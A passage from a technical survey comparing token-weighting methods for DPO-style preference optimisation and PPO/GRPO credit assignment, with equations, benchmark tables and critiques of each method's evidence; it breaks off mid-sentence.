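Huang and colleagues get weights from the reference policy itself by prompting it to judge each pair. Their method, AttentionPO, uses attention, the mechanism by which each position in a language model draws information from earlier positions. In every layer, attention gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to one.

AttentionPO prompts for a one-token verdict, A or B, on the two responses, which appear without their labels. It takes the last layer's attention from the verdict token to every token of both responses and averages it over the attention heads. It repeats this with the responses in the opposite order and averages the two results. It then rescales each response's weights to average 1, so that the response's length counts as it does in DPO. This requires two extra forward passes per pair and no additional training.

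AttentionPO resets the first token's weight to the average because language models tend to attend heavily to that token whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first token received about 8% of the attention.

The resulting weights are very uneven. In the supervised Llama-3-8B model, the most heavily weighted token of a chosen response received 12% of the response's attention on average. The average response had 269 tokens, so this token counted about 33 times as much as an average one. Many of the most heavily weighted tokens were words such as "True", "No" and "Negative", which may have been important to the verdict or may only have resembled one.

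Such uneven weights also make the paper's theoretical guarantee uninformative. Huang and colleagues bound the distance between the policy their derivation produces and the true optimum for the weighted objective. The bound is small only if all the weights are close to 1. With weights around 33, the bound would be far above 1, the largest value this distance can take.

The next table compares equal weights with attention weights for a supervised Llama-3-8B model and the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and GPT-4o-mini judged both tests. The last row shows results when each model trained with weights from the other model's attention.

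| Training | Supervised, AlpacaEval 2 | Supervised, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 9.9 | 33.6 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 22.9 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 54.0 |
| AttentionPO, own attention | 21.6 | 49.7 | 60.8 | 52.1 |
| AttentionPO, other model's attention | 27.0 | 58.2 | 48.5 | 45.7 |

With its own attention, each model gained 11 to 12 points over DPO on one test (Arena-Hard for the supervised model, AlpacaEval 2 for the Instruct model) and lost 1 to 2 points on the other. The supervised model's gain may come partly from length, since its answers on Arena-Hard were 26% longer than DPO's. Length can't explain the Instruct model's gain, because AlpacaEval 2 controls for it. On a supervised Mistral-7B model, AttentionPO beat DPO on both tests but scored lower on MT-Bench (5.36 against 5.85).

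Of the five layers tested in the 32-layer Instruct model, the last worked best, and the first worked better than those in the middle. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention reveals what decided the verdict, because the model hasn't yet combined information from different tokens in the first layer. Attention there can depend on each token's identity and position, but not on any comparison of the two responses. Combining attention across all the layers reduced the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 60.8% to 54.8%.

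Huang and colleagues say they do not assume attention is interpretable. They did not test random or shuffled weights, so uneven weights might help for reasons unrelated to how the judge processes the responses.

They also asked the model to split each response into phrases and score each phrase's importance from 1 to 5. The model often failed to reproduce the response accurately, so only about 10,000 of the 60,000 pairs were usable. After five passes over those pairs, the trained model reached 58.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 61.4% on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard result is 9 points higher than with attention, though the filtering may have helped by selecting easier or cleaner pairs.

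### When the judge is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that the judge's mistakes carry over into the token weights. If a judge penalises 85 and misses 37, training pushes harder against correct arithmetic and could do more damage than with equal weights. Such mistakes are plausible because GPT-4 often accepted wrong maths answers in the study by Zheng and colleagues, and a judge that accepts a wrong answer has not found the token that caused it.

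AttentionPO has another problem because the judge isn't given the preference label. If the judge picks the response that the dataset rejects, perhaps because of a confident opening phrase, its attention may fall on that phrase, which training then penalises most. The method doesn't remove pairs on which the verdict and the label disagree.

In TIS-DPO and TGDPO, the models that supply the weights usually learn from the same preference pairs as the final model, so biased labels can affect both the weights and which response in each pair the training favours.

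The last row of the AttentionPO table gives the clearest evidence on this objection. When the Instruct model used the weaker model's attention, it lost its entire advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and fell to 8 points below DPO on Arena-Hard. The supervised model improved on both tests with the stronger model's attention. Whether weighting helps can therefore depend on the quality of the judge.

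TGDPO was much less sensitive to the quality of the model supplying its token rewards. Zhu and colleagues took token rewards from two DPO models whose AlpacaEval 2 win rates were 34.8% and 41.7%. The models trained with those rewards reached 42.8% and 43.9%, and their Arena-Hard scores were equal. But the two DPO models differed only in β, so the weaker one may have ranked tokens in much the same way, only with smaller changes from the reference policy. A model that systematically gave low rewards to the wrong tokens would be a harder test.

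TIS-DPO also tolerated some bad labels. When Liu and colleagues swapped the responses in 20% of the pairs, its safety score fell from 96.7% to 93.2%, while DPO's fell from 74.4% to 65.2%. As in the tests of Dr. DPO, the swaps were random, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the labels were consistently biased.

These differences may depend partly on how uneven the weights are. Widening TIS-DPO's clipping range from (−0.5, 1.5) to (−4, 8) lowered its win rate against DPO from 79.3% to 69.4%. The wider range allows a chosen token's weight to reach almost 3,000, so a single misjudged token can dominate a response. A tighter range reduces this risk, but it also limits how much a correct judgement can help, as with the weight of 1.65 on the false operand.

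Before training, it would be useful to test the weights by planting known errors in correct responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did with the job offer. Some of the errors should be followed by steps that are valid given the error. The weights should be high on the planted error and low on the valid steps after it. Agreement with the overall verdict isn't enough, because a judge can reject "48 + 37 = 85" for the right reason or just because 85 is not 75.

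## Token weights computed from the model being trained

Several methods compute token weights from the model being trained, using its gradients, the change in each token's probability, or its probabilities and internal representations. This avoids relying on an outside judge, which needs extra models or extra passes over the data and whose mistakes carry over into training. However, none of these signals directly measures whether a token is at fault. For instance, a mistake can produce a large gradient, but so can a correct but surprising word.

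Token weights change the overall strength of the training signal as well as how it is distributed across tokens. If every rejected token has a weight of one half, the loss is DPO-Shift with f = 0.5, which treats all rejected tokens alike. A method therefore has to beat equal weights with the same average to show that it has found the right tokens.

### Gradient alignment

The condition for likelihood displacement depends on the inner product of the two responses' gradients, ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩. If gₜ is the gradient of the log-probability of rejected token t, this inner product is a sum over tokens:

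⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ = Σₜ ⟨g⁺, gₜ⟩

Penalising a token lowers the probability of the chosen response if the token's term is positive and raises it if the term is negative. *GAW-PO* therefore reduces the penalty most for tokens with the largest positive terms.

Suppose the chosen response in the pen example is "48 + 27 = 75". The gradients for 85 after "48 + 37 =" and for 75 after "48 + 27 =" should both strengthen the model's addition, so their inner product is probably positive and 85 gets a low weight. The false operand 37 competes with 27 after "48 +", so the inner product of their gradients is probably negative and 37 gets a high weight. In principle, the method can thus spare the correct arithmetic that TIS-DPO still penalised.

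The weights take four steps to compute:

1. For each pair, add up the gradients of the chosen tokens, dividing each by 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability.
2. Average the results over the whole dataset.
3. For each rejected token, take the inner product of its gradient with its own pair's direction and with the dataset average. Call the larger of the two sₜ.
4. Set wₜ = σ(−sₜ / max|s|), where the maximum is over the tokens of the same rejected response.

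Without the division in step 1, a few surprising tokens would dominate the sum, because a token that the model already predicts confidently has almost no gradient. The division multiplies the gradient by 50 at p = 0.99 and by about 0.6 at p = 0.2. DPO's update doesn't include this division, so the scores only roughly predict how the chosen response's probability will change. The dataset average protects tokens that fit chosen responses in general, even if they don't fit the one in the pair. The pair's own direction gave the larger score for 79% of tokens.

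The ratio in step 4 lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between σ(−1) = 0.27 and σ(1) = 0.73. A token with a score of zero gets a weight of 0.5. Every rejected token's DPO penalty is therefore reduced by at least 27%, and the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest. One extreme score also brings the other tokens' weights closer together. If one token scores 10 and the rest score between −1 and 1, the rest all get weights between 0.47 and 0.53.

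The running gradient example can show how much of the protection comes from the smaller total penalty. Its inner product is 12, so suppose the rejected response has three tokens that contribute 8, 5 and −1. Leaving out the rescaling and the dataset average, a small step gives:

| Weights on the three rejected tokens | Weighted inner product | Change in the chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (DPO) | 12 | −3 |
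| 0.38, 0.38, 0.38 | 4.6 | +4.4 |
| 0.27, 0.35, 0.53 (GAW-PO) | 3.4 | +5.6 |

Here, equal weights with the same average already deliver 7.4 of the 8.6 points of improvement.

GAW-PO measures gradients on an adapter, a set of about 160 million parameters attached to the frozen model, because storing a full gradient for every token would be impractical with a 7-billion-parameter model. Forward-mode differentiation then computes the inner products of all the rejected tokens' gradients with one direction in a single pass. The computation took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a full training run, so the first run takes about two and a half times as much GPU time as DPO. Later runs on the same data can reuse the token weights. However, these weights describe the model before preference training and stay fixed while the model changes.

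### GAW-PO against other losses

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers. The table gives scores at β = 0.1, along with those of TIS-DPO, which had the best average of the other methods.

| Benchmark | Subject | Before | DPO | TIS-DPO | GAW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition maths | 5.73 | 6.28 | 6.46 | 7.36 |
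| AIME 2025 | competition maths | 6.88 | 8.33 | 8.47 | 7.95 |
| MATH | competition maths | 67.70 | 68.69 | 69.41 | 70.35 |
| Omega 500 | maths | 11.53 | 12.27 | 12.33 | 11.60 |
| AGI Eval | reasoning | 58.51 | 60.31 | 60.12 | 61.15 |
| BBH | reasoning | 44.40 | 45.45 | 45.33 | 49.81 |
| HumanEval+ | programming | 68.84 | 71.63 | 71.87 | 73.52 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 20.30 | 21.36 | 21.88 | 24.78 |
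| MBPP+ | programming | 56.38 | 56.71 | 57.13 | 57.73 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 31.47 | 33.26 | 34.08 | 29.76 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 66.75 | 66.91 | 67.70 | 67.92 |
| Average | | 39.86 | 41.02 | 41.34 | 41.99 |

GAW-PO had the highest average score of the methods tested, which also included DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. Its average was 0.97 points above DPO's, with the largest gains on BBH and LiveCodeBench. On GPQA it scored 3.5 points below DPO and also below the starting model. Its score on Omega 500 was lower too, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

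The 0.97-point lead may come partly from the learning rate, which was 10⁻⁵ for GAW-PO and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. In a later comparison across values of β, both methods used 10⁻⁵ and performed similarly when β was large.

### What happens at a very small beta

That comparison ran from β = 0.2 down to β = 0.002. DPO did best at about 0.02, where it was competitive with GAW-PO and sometimes better. At lower values its performance fell quickly, and almost none remained at 0.002. GAW-PO improved as β fell and reached its best average, 47.82, at 0.002. That average was higher than DPO's at every β tested, so GAW-PO's advantage does not depend on a bad β for DPO.

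Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised GAW-PO's average by 5.8 points, about six times its lead over DPO at β = 0.1. The weights therefore seem to help mainly by making a very small β usable.

At β = 0.002, the margin must reach 1,000 before the σ factor drops to 0.12, so the push hardly fades during training. DPO keeps pushing the rejected response down as hard as it pushes the chosen one up. GAW-PO's weights average 0.489, so its upward push is about twice as strong as its downward push. In the running gradient example, this ratio, 2.04, is just inside the disentanglement band of 1.33 to 2.08, and the chosen response gains probability while the rejected one loses it.

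Equal weights of 0.489 would give the same ratio. The researchers tested this at β = 0.002, along with random weights drawn once for each token from between 0 and 1:

| Benchmark | GAW-PO | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 76.63 | 76.71 | 76.61 |
| Omega 500 | 12.33 | 13.20 | 13.53 |
| BBH | 67.79 | 64.96 | 63.96 |
| HumanEval+ | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.01 | 28.01 | 26.15 |
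| MBPP+ | 59.11 | 55.85 | 54.20 |
| MMLU | 69.98 | 68.03 | 67.86 |
| Average of all 11 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

Attenuation, the overall reduction in the penalty, prevents the collapse without identifying which tokens caused it. With equal weights, the model scored 45.73 at a β where DPO had lost nearly all its performance. Alignment, meaning lower weights on the tokens whose gradients agree with the chosen response, adds another 2.09 points. The table does not include DPO at β = 0.02, so it does not show how much attenuation improves on well-tuned DPO.

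More than half of the 2.09 points comes from HumanEval+. On the other ten benchmarks, gradient alignment scores an average of 1.0 point higher than equal weights.

Another experiment suggests that the HumanEval+ scores are fragile at this β. The researchers replaced the dataset average with the averages of K clusters of chosen gradients. With two clusters, HumanEval+ fell to 63.0, about the same as with equal weights, while with four or eight it stayed at 75.6. All three versions use gradient alignment, so a drop of that size can happen without removing it. Four clusters gave the best overall average of the clustered versions, 47.94, which is hardly better than the original.

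On MATH, random weights did as well as the aligned ones, and results on the other maths benchmarks were also close. This is surprising because maths seems to be where rejected responses most clearly contain many correct steps. The aligned weights did help with programming, reasoning and general knowledge.

Random weights scored 3.36 points lower than GAW-PO, but they also varied more, ranging from 0 to 1 rather than from 0.27 to 0.73. The extra variation could explain some of the gap. As with TIS-DPO, shuffling GAW-PO's own weights would be a fairer test.

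The paper also gives three examples of how the method weights tokens. In one, the prompt asked for a JSON array with no other text, and the rejected response began with a code fence, the marker that sets off a block of code. The opening fence got a high weight and the closing fence a lower one. In another example, without that instruction, the same opening fence got a low weight. In a chemistry answer, the token "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong. Good token credit should work this way, with more weight on the error than on what follows from it, but three selected examples don't show how often this happens.

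### Credit that changes during training

Zhao and colleagues argue that fixed token weights go out of date as the model learns. Their method, Se-DPO, computes each token's credit from its implicit reward, as TGDPO does, but updates the credit at every training step.

To decide how much weight a token should get, they treat its implicit reward as a true reward rₜ plus independent noise with variance vₜ. The weighted sum of the implicit rewards then has variance Σ wₜ²vₜ. They minimise this variance while holding the total signal, Σ wₜ|rₜ|, fixed. With k as the Lagrange multiplier, the minimum satisfies 2wₜvₜ = k|rₜ|, so

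wₜ ∝ |rₜ| / vₜ

For two tokens with true rewards of 2 and 1 and noise variances of 1 and 2, the formula gives weights in the ratio 4 to 1, or 1.6 and 0.4 when scaled to average 1. These weights raise the ratio of the signal to its standard deviation from 1.73, its value with equal weights, to 2.12.

Neither quantity in the formula is known, so Se-DPO uses a proxy for each. It uses the size of the implicit reward for the true reward, and the entropy of the reference policy's next-token distribution for the noise. This entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens. Zhao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between this entropy and the variance of the implicit reward over the second half of training. However, that variance can include changes due to learning as well as noise.

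A small network combines the two stand-ins into a weight for each token, and Se-DPO scales the weights to average 1 within each response. This prevents the network from shrinking every weight, but it is trained on the same preference loss as the language model and can still lower that loss by shifting weight between tokens. If a chosen response has two tokens with implicit rewards of 2 and 0, changing their weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0) doubles the response's weighted reward without changing the language model. Training therefore pushes the network towards favouring tokens that widen the margin, whether or not they were responsible for the preference.

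Se-DPO also ignores the sign of the implicit reward. A chosen token that has become much less likely can get a high weight, so training raises its probability more strongly. TGDPO would give the same token a low weight.

To see whether token credit changes during training, Zhao and colleagues ranked tokens by weight early in a run and again at the end, then compared the top fifth of each ranking. The two groups overlapped by 33.6%. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 20%, so the early weights were a poor guide to the final ones. In a separate DPO run, where tokens were ranked by the size of their implicit reward, the overlap was 56%. These results are a good reason not to freeze the weights early, but they don't show that the weights need to keep changing, because final weights from an earlier run might work just as well.

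The main control, Static-Credit, does not settle this either. It is a version of Se-DPO that freezes its weights when the initial period of ordinary DPO ends, about 4% of the way through training. It beat DPO by at most 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.1 on Arena-Hard. TGDPO, which takes its weights from a finished DPO run, did better than Static-Credit on both tests in all four settings.

The next table compares Se-DPO with DPO. The first two columns of scores are win rates without length control, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

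| Model and reward model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, Se-DPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, Se-DPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 | 47.2 | 30.4 | 42.6 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 50.6 | 36.2 | 43.3 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 | 34.2 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 44.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

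Se-DPO beat DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in every setting. Its largest AlpacaEval 2 gain was with Llama-3-8B and ArmoRM, where the length-controlled win rate rose from 38.2% to 47.4%. Its answers there were 21% longer than DPO's, but this metric adjusts for length, so longer answers don't explain the gain. The DPO scores exactly match those in the TGDPO paper and may have been taken from it, in which case differences in training code or evaluation could account for part of the gap.

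The fall on MT-Bench from 8.2 to 6.9 leaves the model a full point below where it started. With PairRM, where the score fell to 7.4, Se-DPO averaged about 9.5 on writing, roleplay, science and humanities, but only 4.5 on reasoning, 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on maths. The paper has no category scores for DPO, so it isn't clear how much of that weakness is new. A judge may rate the model's open-ended answers highly even if its reasoning has become worse.

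The fall occurred only in the two Llama-3-8B settings, which updated every parameter and used β = 0.01. The smaller models used adapters and β = 0.1. Greater drift from the reference policy may have caused the fall, and training Llama-3-8B with a larger β would help test this.

The gains also seem to depend on when the weighting starts. With Llama-3.2-3B, Se-DPO scored 22.1% on Arena-Hard when weighting began immediately, 28.8% when the first 4% of training used ordinary DPO, 22.8% when the first 20% did, and 25.2% when the first 50% did. Ordinary DPO throughout scored 23.2%, so two of the four settings did worse than no weighting. The scores don't rise or fall steadily with the length of the initial DPO period, which suggests that some of the difference is chance. Se-DPO added little training time, increasing it from 97 to 104 minutes.

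### Token ranks under noisy labels

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, use token weights to limit the damage from wrong preference labels. They bound the error that flipped labels introduce into the gradient, add a penalty for departing from equal weights, and minimise the total. The best weight at position t is then

wₜ ∝ exp(−λη · ‖∇δₜ‖)

where η is the probability that the label is wrong and δₜ is the chosen token's log-ratio at that position minus the rejected token's. The coefficient λ, unrelated to the anchor strength, sets how unequal the weights can become. A position gets less weight if its label is likely to be wrong or its gradient is large, since a wrong label does more damage there.

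Computing these quantities for every token would be expensive, and η is unknown. PORT therefore uses F, a token's rank by probability among all the tokens in the batch, on a scale from 0 to 1:

wₜ = γ · exp(−ρ(F⁻ₜ − F⁺ₜ))

The minus sign in the exponent is correct. If the model ranks the rejected token above the chosen one, its ranking contradicts the label at that position, and the weight falls. The caption of the paper's overview diagram has a plus sign instead, which would raise the weight at those positions.

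Over 8,752 tokens, the difference in rank had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it explains only about a fifth of that quantity's variation. Like Dr. DPO's weights, these weights can also penalise correct labels that the model hasn't learned yet. The proof also assumes that swapping the two responses leaves the weight unchanged, but a swap reverses the sign of the exponent in the practical formula.

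A more basic problem is that PORT pairs tokens by position. Suppose the chosen response is "48 + 27 = 75" and the rejected one is "So 48 + 37 = 85". The extra word shifts the rest of the rejected response by one place, so PORT compares the wrong operand, 37, with the chosen response's equals sign, and the final 85 with padding. Natural responses to the same prompt rarely line up word for word, so after the first few tokens PORT mostly compares unrelated words.

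With the experiments' settings, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, every weight also falls between 1.11 and 2.02, so PORT gives every token more weight than DPO does, including the ones it is supposed to suppress. On a held-out set, Zhu and colleagues measured the log-probability margin between chosen and rejected responses under their true labels. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 at ρ = 0.3 increased this margin from 0.09 to 0.31, while changing ρ at γ = 1.5 only moved it between 0.26 and 0.31. Much of PORT's effect may come from the overall scale of the weights, but the main comparisons don't test this because they don't include DPO with a constant weight of 1.5.

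PORT nevertheless did well in those comparisons. With 30% of the labels in the AlpacaFarm dataset flipped, LLaMA2-7B trained with PORT reached a win rate of 67.6% against the starting model, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for SamS, a method that selects which pairs to train on. With Qwen3-4B, PORT reached 53.6% and SamS 53.8%.

Zhu and colleagues also trained on harmlessness preferences with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A classifier rated 53% of PORT's responses safe, compared with 38% for DPO and 48% for Dr. DPO. When they made close pairs more likely to have wrong labels, which is more realistic, the figures were 49% for PORT, 38% for DPO and 44% for Dr. DPO. Each figure comes from the same 100 prompts, so PORT's lead over Dr. DPO is about five responses in both tests.

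A model that had lost the ability to answer questions could still score well on this safety test. When one prompt asked how to push a sister into a river, PORT's model replied with a rambling story about Mother's Day, and the classifier counted the reply as harmless.

### Similarity between the two responses

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, give more weight to tokens that have a close counterpart in the other response. Their method, OTPO, finds these tokens with optimal transport, which matches two distributions so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. OTPO measures the distance between two tokens using their hidden representations in the model's last layer.

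If Γᵢⱼ is the amount matched between chosen token i and rejected token j, the weights are

w⁺ᵢ = Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ and w⁻ⱼ = Σᵢ Γᵢⱼ

OTPO gives less weight to a token with no close counterpart in the other response. It then rescales both sets of weights so that each adds up to the number of tokens in the shorter response.

Li and colleagues reason that content found in both responses is more likely to answer the prompt, while the rest may be padding. GAW-PO follows nearly the opposite reasoning and tends to protect shared content in the rejected response. In the pen example, 48, the plus sign and the equals sign occur in both responses, so OTPO would probably emphasise them. But "48 +" follows the same text in both responses, so those tokens have identical log-ratios. If their weights are also equal, their contributions cancel and the extra weight has no effect. OTPO seems better suited to separating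 relevant sentences from irrelevant ones than to finding a single wrong number.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, OTPO had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO, but a lower raw win rate. Li and colleagues also tested a version that gives every token within a response the same weight, ignoring similarity but keeping the total weight equal across the two responses. For example, if one response has 200 tokens and the other 300, each token in the longer one gets a weight of two thirds. Another version uses the transport weights but keeps each response's original total.

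| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.14 | 51.52 | 2,168 |
| Equal weights, equal totals | 52.60 | 46.36 | 1,796 |
| Transport weights, original totals | 48.51 | 52.12 | 2,167 |
| OTPO: transport weights, equal totals | 53.37 | 47.58 | 1,791 |

Giving both responses the same total weight made the answers 17% shorter and provided 4.46 points of OTPO's 5.23-point gain. Transport weights added the remaining 0.77 points, but only 0.37 points when the totals were not equalised. Most of the benefit came from removing an imbalance in length between the two responses. A simpler similarity measure scored 53.28%, almost as well as optimal transport.

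The length-controlled gains were smaller, between 0.5 and 1.7 points, in the other three combinations of model and dataset. Two experts also compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 50 questions. They preferred OTPO's answers 62% and 64% of the time, and DPO's 46% and 50%. The sample is small, but this is some evidence that people like the shorter answers too.

AAO (Ambiguity Awareness Optimization) takes the opposite approach and gives less weight to tokens with a close match in the other response. *GAW-PO* reports an average of 40.52 for AAO, half a point below DPO, but it tested AAO with fixed thresholds, whereas the original method learns them. AAO matches tokens by their input embeddings, which ignore context, so it can treat a wrong number as shared content just because the same number appears somewhere in the chosen response.

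### Sensitivity of the final prediction

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) computes weights from how strongly each token affects the model's last prediction. The method, TI-DPO, takes the largest logit at the last step of the response and computes that logit's gradient with respect to each earlier token's embedding. A token's importance is the sum of the absolute values in its gradient.

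The last prediction is often a full stop or the marker that ends the response, so a token can strongly affect it without having anything to do with why a rater rejected the response. Like other measures of sensitivity, this one can't distinguish a helpful token from a harmful one.

TI-DPO mixes the importance scores with a bell curve centred on the middle of the response. Yang and colleagues intend this to correct for language models' tendency to neglect the middle of long texts. The curve gives a token in the middle about seven times as much weight as one at either end, which suits worked solutions poorly because their final answer comes last.

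Yang and colleagues also add a triplet loss. During training, the model generates a third response, and the loss pulls that response towards the chosen one and away from the rejected one. The full method averaged 62.3 over six benchmarks and three base models, compared with 57.7 for DPO and 61.1 for TIS-DPO.

They tested the parts of the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Averaged over six categories of task, the scores were:

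| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 54.0 |
| Random weights | 55.2 |
| Equal weights | 56.6 |
| Without the triplet loss | 58.3 |
| Full TI-DPO | 60.7 |

Here the token weights add about 4 points over equal weights, much more than in the tests of GAW-PO and OTPO. The gain has not appeared on another model so far. In *GAW-PO*'s comparison on Olmo 3, TI-DPO without the triplet loss averaged 40.91, slightly below DPO's 41.02. The gain might require the triplet loss, or the weights might suit some models and tasks better than others.

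### When only a few tokens can be wrong

Token credit is easier to assign when the output has a fixed structure. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, train models to extract information from text as JSON records, where a record might label a phrase as a method or a task. Most remaining mistakes are wrong labels, wrong links between records, or missing or extra records. The chosen and rejected outputs can therefore be nearly identical.

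The researchers build the pairs from realistic mistakes. Experts supply 40% of them, based on ambiguities that came up during annotation. For the rest, they run the supervised model on held-out examples and count how often it confuses each label with each other label. They then swap a correct label for one the model often confuses with it, change a link, or add or remove a record. Each rejected output keeps a valid format, so the model can't learn to spot it by broken syntax.

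Gradient dilution is one of two problems that Fodeh and colleagues identify with DPO on such pairs. Brackets, field names and other shared tokens take up much of the update. The dilution may be smaller than one would expect from the number of shared tokens, because tokens before the first difference have the same preceding text in both outputs and their gradients cancel exactly. Only shared tokens after that point can dilute the update.

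The other problem, preferred-token erosion, is likelihood displacement at a single token. Suppose the correct and incorrect labels each start with a probability of 0.30, and training reduces them to 0.20 and 0.02. The margin at that token grows by 2.3, but the correct label loses a third of its probability, probably to another wrong label.

TAB-PO adds a supervised term for correct tokens that the model is not yet confident about. The term acts like an anchor applied token by token, with a positive λ below a confidence threshold and zero above it. It therefore applies to a label the model is unsure of, but not to a bracket it already predicts with near certainty. TAB-PO directly raises the probability of the tokens most at risk, whereas GAW-PO protects the chosen response by weakening the penalty on the rejected one.

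On SciERC, a test of extracting entities and relations from scientific text, TAB-PO scored 11.59% higher for labels and links than the supervised model, in relative terms (a score of 60 would become about 67). It also beat the strongest sequence-level and token-level variants of DPO in every comparison. The improvement over the supervised model reflects both the new pairs and the new loss, so we can't tell from it how much the token-level term contributes by itself.

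## Token weights in reinforcement learning

The token weights in the last two sections apply to pairs collected before training. Likelihood displacement and uneven token credit also occur in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own recent responses. PPO uses a second network to estimate each token's credit. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which developers often use for maths and reasoning, gives every token in a response the same credit.

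### How PPO and GRPO assign credit

Both algorithms give each token an advantage Aₜ, which measures how much better the result was than expected. They maximise the average over tokens of

min(qₜAₜ, clip(qₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ), where qₜ = π(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ)

Here π_old is the version of the model that generated the response. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient for the current batch once its probability has risen by 20%. On the first update qₜ is 1, so each token's gradient is multiplied by its advantage.

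In PPO, the reward model's score usually arrives at the last token, while every token receives a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The second network, the critic, estimates V(s), the average reward still to come from state s. If token yₜ leads from s to s′, its contribution is

δₜ = rₜ + V(s′) − V(s)

The advantage adds up these contributions from token t onwards, often giving later ones less weight.

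In the pen example, suppose again that the model writes the false operand 37 a tenth of the time, always adds correctly afterwards, and gets a reward of −1 for a wrong answer. If we ignore the drift penalty, a perfect critic would estimate the expected reward as −0.1 before the operand and −1 after a 37, so the advantage of 37 is −0.9 and the advantage of 85 is zero. PPO can therefore assign credit correctly from a single final reward, but only if its critic is accurate.

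GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives every token in response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If nine of ten responses are right and one ends in "48 + 37 = 85", each right response gets an advantage of +0.33 and the wrong one gets −3. GRPO applies that −3 to 85 and the plus sign as well as to 37. The positive and negative advantages have equal totals apart from their sign, so when responses have similar lengths, GRPO, like DPO, pushes right responses up about as hard as it pushes wrong ones down. If all ten responses are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero.

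### Spreading the PPO reward over the response

A critic is harder to train when the only informative reward comes at the end of a long response. Two early methods, both from 2024, add intermediate rewards.

The first is Attention-Based Credit (ABC), which Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take from the reward model's own attention. They average the last layer's attention over its heads and rescale it so that the weights αₜ on the response tokens add up to one. If R is the reward model's score, token t receives

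rₜ = b · αₜ · R, plus (1 − b) · R if it is the last token

where b, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the score ABC spreads out. The total reward of each response is still R, so the best policy is the same as before.

The split does change PPO's updates, because a token's advantage includes only rewards from that token onwards. Suppose that in "48 + 37 = 85", 37 gets 60% of the attention and the other four tokens get 10% each. With b = 1, the rewards from 37 onwards add up to −0.8, but 85 gets only −0.1. The correct 48 at the start still gets the full −1 before PPO subtracts the critic's estimate.

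Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary PPO and with a method that spreads the reward evenly over all tokens. The table shows the average reward during training, which is on a different scale for each task.

| Task and model | Ordinary PPO | Even spread | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Reddit summaries, GPT-J 6B | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

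On film reviews, ABC reached ordinary PPO's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly across tokens gave 0.66 of the 0.77-point improvement, even though it doesn't identify which tokens mattered. The even spread also kept training stable when GPT-2 had to write longer reviews, where ordinary PPO often failed. Much of the benefit for long responses therefore seems to come from receiving rewards earlier. A judge preferred ABC's dialogue answers to ordinary PPO's 69% of the time, but that comparison did not include the even spread.

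Attention is never negative, so ABC gives every token a reward of the same sign. A good sentence in a poor response gets a share of the blame. *RED* (2024) avoids this by rewarding each token with the change it makes to the reward model's score:

rₜ = R(x, y₁ … yₜ) − R(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token that raises the score gets a positive reward even if the final score is low. This requires scoring unfinished responses, which reward models usually don't see in training. *SCAR* (2025) argues that attention is only a rough guide to importance. It instead uses Shapley values, from game theory, to divide the reward among segments of text according to how much each contributes.

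The second early method, Reinforced Token Optimisation (RTO), uses DPO's implicit token rewards. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, first train a model π_DPO on preference pairs, then run PPO with the reward

rₜ = β₁ log(π_DPO(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)) − β₂ log(π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)), plus β₃R if t is the last token

The first term rewards tokens that DPO made more likely, and the second penalises drift. By the formula for the best policy in the first section, the optimum is proportional to

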